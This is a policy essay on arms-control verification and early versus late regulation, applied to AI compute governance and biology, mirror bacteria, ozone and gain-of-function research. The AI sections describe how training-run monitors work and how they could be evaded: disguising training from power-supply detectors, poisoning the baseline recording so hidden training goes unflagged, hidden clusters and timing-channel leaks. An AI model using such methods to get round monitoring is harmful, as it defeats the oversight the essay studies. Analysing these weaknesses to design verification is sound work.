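| Easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Cases | Examples | What states managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Limits they could check from a distance |
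| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many limits, checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some limits, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| No | Yes | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 | Almost none |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the "dead zone". Inspectors would have to look closely to find a violation, but a close look would reveal too much. Spacecraft entered the dead zone in the 1970s, when craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also be used to wreck it, and armies and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that the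 shuttle was harmless.

### Does the technology cause the outcome?

Long-range missiles are the best evidence that it matters whether a weapon can be told apart from civilian technology, because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The United States wanted inspections, and the Soviet Union refused them. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972.

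But American satellites also improved in those years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) credits them with making the same agreement possible, even though Vaynman co-wrote both papers. The superpowers' missile forces had also become more equal. Because these changes happened at the same time, it is hard to separate their effects by comparing cases.

Some of the ratings also leave room for judgement. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology got the same scores because both are common in industry and rare as weapons in armed forces, and their military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone, after examining whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in each negotiation. This is a reasonable way to explain past negotiations, but it comes close to choosing the category based on the outcome.

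Politics can also end an agreement when the technology has not changed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*), although missile silos are as visible as ever. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes her later argument that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible. The 2023 paper claims only that technology has its own effect, other things being equal.

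### How inspections can make a country less safe

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to explain why states don't simply let inspectors in everywhere. One of two rivals could secretly build a weapon. In each period an attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under the punishment for getting caught, and S is the largest reward the other side can offer for obeying. Monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability τ. The cheat loses the reward if that happens or if the finished weapon appears. Ignoring the discount on future gains, obeying is at least as attractive as cheating when

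[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λG − k

Suppose k = 1, G = 50 and S = 10. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors have to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20%, they have to catch seven in eight. So when a weapon can be built faster, monitoring has to be much better.

States cannot always allow enough monitoring to deter cheating, because inspectors also learn things that would help their side in a war. If they learn enough, their side would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

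Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the office that hid weapons work and guarded him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

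Negotiators can sometimes design a less revealing inspection. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower checks. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

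### The treaty that Biopreparat broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no standing inspection system. Its drafters deliberately left one out, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to find inspections too intrusive. Vaynman and Volpe think the United States may also have seen little need for them. It had already given up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and it assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

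The Soviet Union expanded its programme instead. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products but secretly developed weapons from diseases such as plague. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

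The case only partly supports the theory. Cheating was very hard to detect, as expected in the dead zone, but the theory also implies that states would hardly ever sign a treaty there. Vaynman and Volpe count the case as moderate support and suggest that having no treaty might have been better than having this one. The convention did not effectively constrain either superpower, since the United States had stopped its weapons program before it existed and the Soviet Union continued its own after signing. The convention did give Britain and the United States legal grounds to press Moscow after Pasechnik's disclosures. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in the early 2000s after strong opposition from the biotechnology industry.

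The chemical industry eventually accepted inspections. A plant that makes nerve agents can look like an ordinary chemical factory from outside, so inspectors have to go in, where they might see trade secrets. But by the 1990s the industry had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, and many governments already inspected it for safety. Companies helped negotiators design the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules, which let a site lock up documents and cover sensitive equipment during a visit. This problem is much smaller for missile silos, because nobody has to enter one to count it.

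AI companies resemble biotechnology firms more than chemical firms in that their methods are new and valuable, and competitors could copy them quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in, but they would be far less willing to admit a rival government's inspectors.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with good instruments, a government must decide how much doubt it will accept. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some suspicious sites each year. In August 1960 it suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviet Union dropped the idea in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States was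 asking for seven, and Nikita Khrushchev was again willing to consider two or three.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Suppose that instruments leave 100 unexplained tremors a year, that ten of these are secret tests, and that inspectors pick sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Once a seismologist has calculated these odds, only a government can decide which are good enough to sign a treaty on. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, even the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many inspections were necessary.

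Khrushchev withdrew the offer in July, according to the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, and the American and British envoys said they would accept a narrower ban without inspections. The resulting treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

### What a declaration of AI training would need

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because they think military AI will be hard to tell from civilian AI and inspections would reveal too much about other weapons and products. They suggest that states regulate the use of such technologies rather than their possession, though this means responding only after the damage is done.

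Training is easier to observe than AI in general, because a large run needs a data centre that is as easy to locate as a missile silo. But the data centre's use is as hard to identify as a fermenter's, because the same chips can run a public chatbot one day and analyse military intelligence the next, and the building looks the same from outside.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a limited deal between the United States and China. Neither country would allow a training run above an agreed amount of compute on certain chips unless it had declared the run in advance and the run was monitored. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get a warning of what the other was doing.

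To make this work, both countries would need laws requiring laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. An organisation run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports on how the chips were used and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the organisation could ask for managed access to the site. The governments would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond, such as with extra inspections or a loss of access to each other's markets. Other countries with many chips would also have to cooperate, or companies could train models there instead.

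The inspectors would also have to discover a forbidden training run before anybody copied the finished model, because after that they could no longer prevent anything. Daley assumes, but does not try to show, that both governments want to reduce the risk of being surprised. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Better monitoring and better spying

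Vaynman (2021) argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make an agreement easier, and Daley applies the point to AI. A single report that a cluster was busy for certain hours looks harmless, but a series of them, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchase records, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly its country could mobilise computing power for a war. A government also has to worry about what a future AI system might infer from data handed over now.

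Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears espionage provides less data, which leaves its rival more uncertain whether it is cheating. Opponents of the deal in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first government's fear of espionage. In this way, Daley writes, a technically stronger monitor can "narrow the space for agreement".

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access a monitor needs and the access that is safe to give. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe amount falls faster than the amount needed. Daley gives good reasons to worry about this but does not measure either change. The neutron detector shows that a new instrument can also help. It worked because it settled one question and revealed little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have this quality, which he calls "filterability",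 and would let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept.

### What proponents propose

Supporters of verification reply that AI training relies on physical hardware that inspectors can monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes several layers of checks, including mechanisms on the chips, sensors and network taps outside the chips, and information from staff such as whistleblowers. Layers help because a violator has to evade all of them. Three independent checks that each miss a fifth of violations would together miss fewer than one in a hundred, although an operator might find one trick that defeats several checks.

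*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that inspectors exclude clusters too small or too weak for large training runs and concentrate on the rest. Companies could then continue permitted work, such as running finished models, without a general shutdown. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to combine many small clusters for one large run, which would make excluding them unsafe.

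Hidden clusters are probably the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding unknown ones. If all other checks fail at a known facility, inspectors can at least cut its power. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In about two months, that many H100s could do the amount of computing that analysts think GPT-4's training required in 2022. As training becomes more efficient, smaller sites will matter too.

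Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's count of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but had identified facilities for only 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, and a government with inspectors and legal powers could find many more. Still, a million missing chips could fill a hundred facilities of about 10,000 chips each.

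### Which parts have been tested

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an early test of whether a sensor outside a chip can reveal what the chip is doing. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A program learned how the current looked when the chip was idle or running a finished model, then flagged any other pattern. During a day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

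With this approach, the inspector doesn't have to guess how somebody will disguise training. Kimpson describes two earlier tests in which programs learned from examples of training and then recognised it with 97% and 98% accuracy. Detection fell to as little as 43% against some unfamiliar disguises, though one team raised it back to at least 98% with an extra test.

However, the new method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one type of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some training themselves to check that the alarm still worked.

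The experiment was also small, using a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. If the same false-alarm rate applied to each chip in a cluster of 100,000, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could reduce this by responding only when many chips triggered alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips, but Kimpson did not test that.

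*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every data line into and out of a cluster. The taps would compute a short fingerprint of everything that passed. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint and examine it in a secure facility. An operator could still train a forbidden model but would find it very hard to send the model out over those lines unnoticed. The design is also meant to block subtler leaks, such as messages hidden in the timing of signals.

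| Task | Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images and public records | Works in practice |
| Find small or hidden ones | Sales records, informants, electricity use | Less reliable as sites shrink |
| Check what a chip is doing | Sensor on its power supply | Tested on single chips |
| Check what leaves a cluster | Network taps | A design, with no demonstration device yet |
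| Check a site in person | Inspectors | Possible now, but needs many people |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspections as ready to use but hard to scale. It cites an assessment that the strictest level of AI auditing, which combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Even a perfect record of the computing would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors can measure radiation against an agreed standard, while AI researchers have no comparable way to measure the harm a system might do.

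Governments could start testing these tools together before they agree on a treaty. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing methods later adopted in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles, with unofficial exercises in which chip makers, laboratories and independent scientists measure what each tool detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning.

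## Acting early or acting late

Testing inspection tools before there is a treaty means acting early. The Collingridge dilemma gives a reason to doubt that this works, because officials who act early don't yet know what they are guarding against. But officials who wait have to fight an industry that has grown up around the technology. Three cases from biology and chemistry show how much each problem matters. In the first, scientists warned against an organism that nobody could make. In the second, governments restricted chemicals already in most of the world's refrigerators. In the third, officials started arguing about experiments only after researchers had finished them.

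### A warning about bacteria nobody can make

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Somebody would have to build it, because evolution changes a few parts at a time and could not reverse all of them at once.

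In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to make mirror bacteria. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least ten years away. Some of the group had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells, told *Scientific American* (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that she could list the remaining steps and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never happen. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and mirror DNA more than a thousand units long. Nobody has yet built an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, but once somebody does, the same method should work with mirror parts.

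The danger of mirror bacteria is that other organisms might fail to recognise them. An immune system normally cuts a bacterium's proteins into fragments and uses them to identify the invader. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small gaps in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans.

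A mirror bacterium would not necessarily starve, even though most food also has a handedness. Some nutrients have none, common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on them, and engineers could give a mirror strain the ability to digest ordinary glucose. Adamala and colleagues accept that the mismatch would still be a disadvantage. They also considered making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories. That might prevent most accidental escapes, but once such a strain existed, somebody else could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

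The researchers avoided part of the Collingridge dilemma because they could learn about the mirror organism without making it. A single mirror protein cannot reproduce, so it is safe to test how an immune system responds to one. The researchers' conclusion still extrapolates from molecules to whole ecosystems, but it gave policymakers much more information than Collingridge would have expected at such an early stage.

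### What followed the warning

The response was quick. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. They had met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA fifty years earlier. The organisers planned further conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies began an independent study.

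In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the US government issued a policy that bans federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biology research, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). Privately funded scientists can continue, and the policy also generally allows people to design organisms on a computer. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, notes that no government has yet passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

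Few of them want to defend mirror bacteria. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the authors, has said that nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, though Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving harder than expected. The dispute is mostly about where to stop. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes large mirror proteins, has objected to restrictions on this work, arguing that mirror organisms are a remote prospect and the molecules are useful now. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most research with mirror molecules, but they would forbid anyone to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, is harder to decide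 on because it would help drug makers produce mirror proteins cheaply but would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make.

It is too early to count the warning as an effective constraint. The researchers who changed course were willing to make mirror bacteria but not yet able to. They also gave up very little, since no company sold anything that depended on mirror bacteria and the benefits were speculative. Collingridge was right that it is easy to change direction at this stage. A better test of the warning will be whether researchers still hold back when a laboratory could make mirror bacteria within a few years.

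### Ozone, thirteen years after the hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as safe refrigerants. They don't burn and are not very poisonous, so manufacturers also put them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

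By then CFCs were a large industry, so they are a good test of the late half of the dilemma. Governments first restricted the use that was easiest to give up. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did much the same. World production fell for some years, then rose as other uses grew. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on production.

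In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that negotiators deliberately set the ozone hole aside because scientists still disagreed about its cause. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Research aircraft were flying over Antarctica that month, but the measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine came out after the signing.

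The evidence of harm was good but incomplete. Governments agreed to cut CFCs by half because of it, and soon went further because of stronger evidence. At the beginning of March 1988, DuPont, the largest producer, told US senators that science did not justify drastic cuts. Within weeks, after a major scientific review found that ozone was falling over populated areas too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

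Companies needed the prospect of limits before they would finish developing the substitutes that are often said to explain the treaty's success. The chemistry was feasible, but DuPont, which had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, largely gave up around 1980 because they would cost several times as much and no customer would pay extra without a law. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

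Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped in two ways. Governments could count what the companies produced, and the companies fought regulation much less than thousands of small producers with nothing else to sell would have. They were also the most likely to sell the replacements. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs were only a few per cent of its sales, and it could expect to compete well in a market for more expensive chemicals.

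The technology also changed slowly. In the mid-1980s forecasters commonly expected CFC use to grow by about 3% a year, which means doubling every 23 years. By the control equation, an overseer would then have up to about 34 years to respond, and governments needed less than half of that. Acting late still caused damage, because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until around 2066. But that damage was gradual and mostly reversible, unlike the harm described in the warning about mirror bacteria.

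### How the Montreal Protocol tightens itself

The limits the Montreal Protocol set in 1987 were too weak to save the ozone layer. Most of the treaty's success came from a procedure called adjustment, which lets members change the limits. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, and members can then tighten the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's list. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them, about six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify them.

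Adding a new chemical to the list takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In June 1990, a meeting in London adopted both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment replaced the 50% cut in the original CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. The amendment added other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, and took more than two years to take effect, until August 1992. In November 1992, members used another adjustment to bring the phase-out in industrial countries forward to 1996.

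The procedure lets governments begin before the evidence is complete. In 1987, sceptical governments could accept a modest cut because they expected the panels to report before anyone asked for more, and worried governments could accept it because strengthening it would not require a new treaty. Agreeing to be bound was the slow step, and governments in effect took it once, in advance.

In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the vote has mattered mainly as a threat. A country that strongly objects can also leave the treaty. The procedure applies only to substances already on the treaty's list. Hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, weren't on it, so governments needed an amendment to limit them. They agreed on one in 2016 after years of talks.

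### Viruses that researchers had already made

In 2011 two laboratories changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, in the United States and Japan, combined an altered H5N1 gene with a human flu virus. Scientists call this gain-of-function research, because it gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Supporters want to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds, while critics fear that the virus could escape or that somebody could use the published methods to recreate it.

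The argument began when the two groups tried to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended leaving out the details, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. During that year the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, both papers came out in full, and the US government wrote rules for reviewing similar proposals. The researchers had said they wanted time to explain the benefits and let governments review their policies, and they mostly used the pause for that, but nobody used it to measure how likely an escape was.

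The second pause came from the US government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause initially affected about twenty projects, roughly half of which later received exemptions.

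This time the government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to study the risks and benefits, and the resulting report ran to more than 1,000 pages. The advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of the experiments carried risks large enough to need extra oversight. But Gryphon found that nobody had good enough data on human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review system, before anyone had collected much better data.

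President Trump ordered a third pause on 5 May 2025, a day before a stricter Biden-era policy was due to take effect. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first notice carrying out the order two days later, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The replacement policy was due within 120 days but came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

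| Pause | Who imposed it | Planned length | Actual length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | The researchers | 60 days | One year | Debating publication, writing review rules |
| US funding, 2014 | White House | Until a new policy | Three years and two months | A study of risks and benefits, then a review system |
| US funding, 2025 | White House | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | 19 months by December 2026 | Writing definitions and a new review system |

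The new policy bans federal funding for work that leads to any of seven results and could significantly harm society. These results include a pathogen that spreads more easily, one that resists vaccines, and the revival of an extinct one. An independent board must first review any project that might produce one of these results, ideally within 90 days. A scientist who unexpectedly gets such a result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to do so can lead to a loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

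Even people who want tighter rules have criticised the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said in a report carried by Huxiu that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall thinks it will frighten scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer laboratories and training rather than risk banning research that helps prevent and treat illness.

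CIDRAP reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance, and keeps the 2025 suspension in force until both the guidance and the review system exist. According to Huxiu, 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until then. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so they seem very different from the research on pandemic viruses that prompted the debate.

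While they lasted, all three pauses stopped researchers who were able and willing to continue. But they could not withdraw the two H5N1 recipes, and only the second pause produced much evidence about how dangerous the work is, the question people have disagreed about since 2011.

### What there is to gain by waiting

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what people expect to learn from it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". A company that can build a factory now or next year may prefer to wait, even if the factory looks profitable, because next year it will know more about demand and can still decide not to build.

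Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this to AI laws. Legislators choose between passing a bill now and keeping the power to pass one later, once they know where problems arise. Passing it now reduces their flexibility, because companies build their operations around the law and repealing it takes effort. Rinehart therefore thinks waiting is often the best response to a widening speed gap in a new market, especially as courts and agencies can already use existing law. He also argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

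The same reasoning supports the opposite policy if the technology is harder to undo than the law. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 12 units of harm a year. It has two years to run, and after the first year everybody will know whether it does good or harm.

| Choice | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Release now, and nobody can withdraw it | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 24 = 2.4 |
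| Hold it back for a year, then release it only if it is good | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Release now, and withdraw it after a year if it is harmful | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 |

If regulators can withdraw a product, the best choice is to release it and monitor it, as Rinehart recommends. If they can't, it is better to hold it back. For example, Adamala and colleagues think no countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria from spreading once they were loose, so detecting them would be little help.

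The example assumes that the truth becomes known whether or not anyone uses the product. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm chooses how far to scale it up in each period but can never scale it back down. People learn by doing, because a larger scale reveals more of the effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

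The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gives more weight to gains relative to losses than society does. Suppose it counts gains in full but only 40% of any harm, because other people bear the rest. If the technology has a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 10 units of harm, society expects to lose 2 units. The firm expects to gain 1.6, so it goes ahead.

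The regulator can use any mix of taxes and bans. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows privately and however much it discounts harm. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that speed the maximum for each period, imposes no tax below it, and revises later limits as evidence arrives. Society isn't hurt if the firm goes slower, because a firm that cares less about harm than society does probably has a good reason for holding back.

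They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only this policy both provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway. The second property matters because firms have little reason to respect a limit they expect the government to drop. The results still hold if society can use the extra time to make the technology safer.

The model leaves out several things that matter most in this debate. It has one firm and one regulator, so no rival can overtake a firm that obeys. The regulator can observe how far the firm has gone, enforce the limit at once and revise it every period, so there is no speed gap between them. The model also doesn't specify how low the limit should be for any real technology. It does show that a government can set a useful limit without knowing a company's secrets or motives, provided it can measure scale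 and act promptly.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

A government can also prepare the rest of society while a dangerous capability is still rare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It lasts from the capability's first appearance at the frontier until it is widely available. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. But she thinks that trying to keep such abilities from them permanently would fail and require ever more intrusive surveillance.

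Toner's argument depends on the falling cost of reproducing a fixed level of ability, which also makes chip controls less effective over time. An ability that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

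During the buffer, governments could help hospitals and utilities repair their software, improve disease monitoring, and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged societies to adapt to AI as well as limit what it can do. Toner suggests that companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a new ability, and that researchers can do so by forecasting it clearly enough for work to start before it appears.

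The main weakness is that the buffer may be too short. Open-weight models now trail the frontier by three to ten months, depending on the measure, and few hospitals could replace their computer systems in that time. Toner admits that the plan may fail if AI advances very fast, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models better at hacking. She also limits the plan to misuse by people and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that act against everyone's wishes. No buffer would be long enough to protect whole ecosystems from mirror bacteria, though vaccines and resistant crops might protect some people and farms.

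### When the forecasts are too slow

Toner's second way to lengthen the buffer needs good forecasts, and recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

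| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
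| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters but still badly underestimated it in mathematics. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and his forecast for company revenue may turn out too high.

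If a legislature uses a forecast to set a rule's start date, the date will be off by as much as the forecast is. A rule meant to begin when models nearly mastered FrontierMath would have started more than three years late under Todd's forecast, about as long as the EU took to pass the AI Act. Setting every date earlier by a fixed amount would not fix this, because the errors ranged from a few months to almost three decades. The misses also all come from Todd's 18 months, a single period in which AI sped up, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters will always be too slow.

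Whether to act early or late depends on which mistake would be worse. A law about AI and office jobs can reasonably follow the median forecast, because those forecasts have held up better and a government can correct a late start. Preparations for an irreversible harm should be ready by the earliest plausible date, even though they will probably go unused for a while. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimated that mirror bacteria were ten to 30 years away, the same range that two of the *Science* authors had given in 2025. If AI speeds up biology even half as much as it has sped up mathematics, ten years may be too long to count on.

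## Restraint by scientific communities and AI companies

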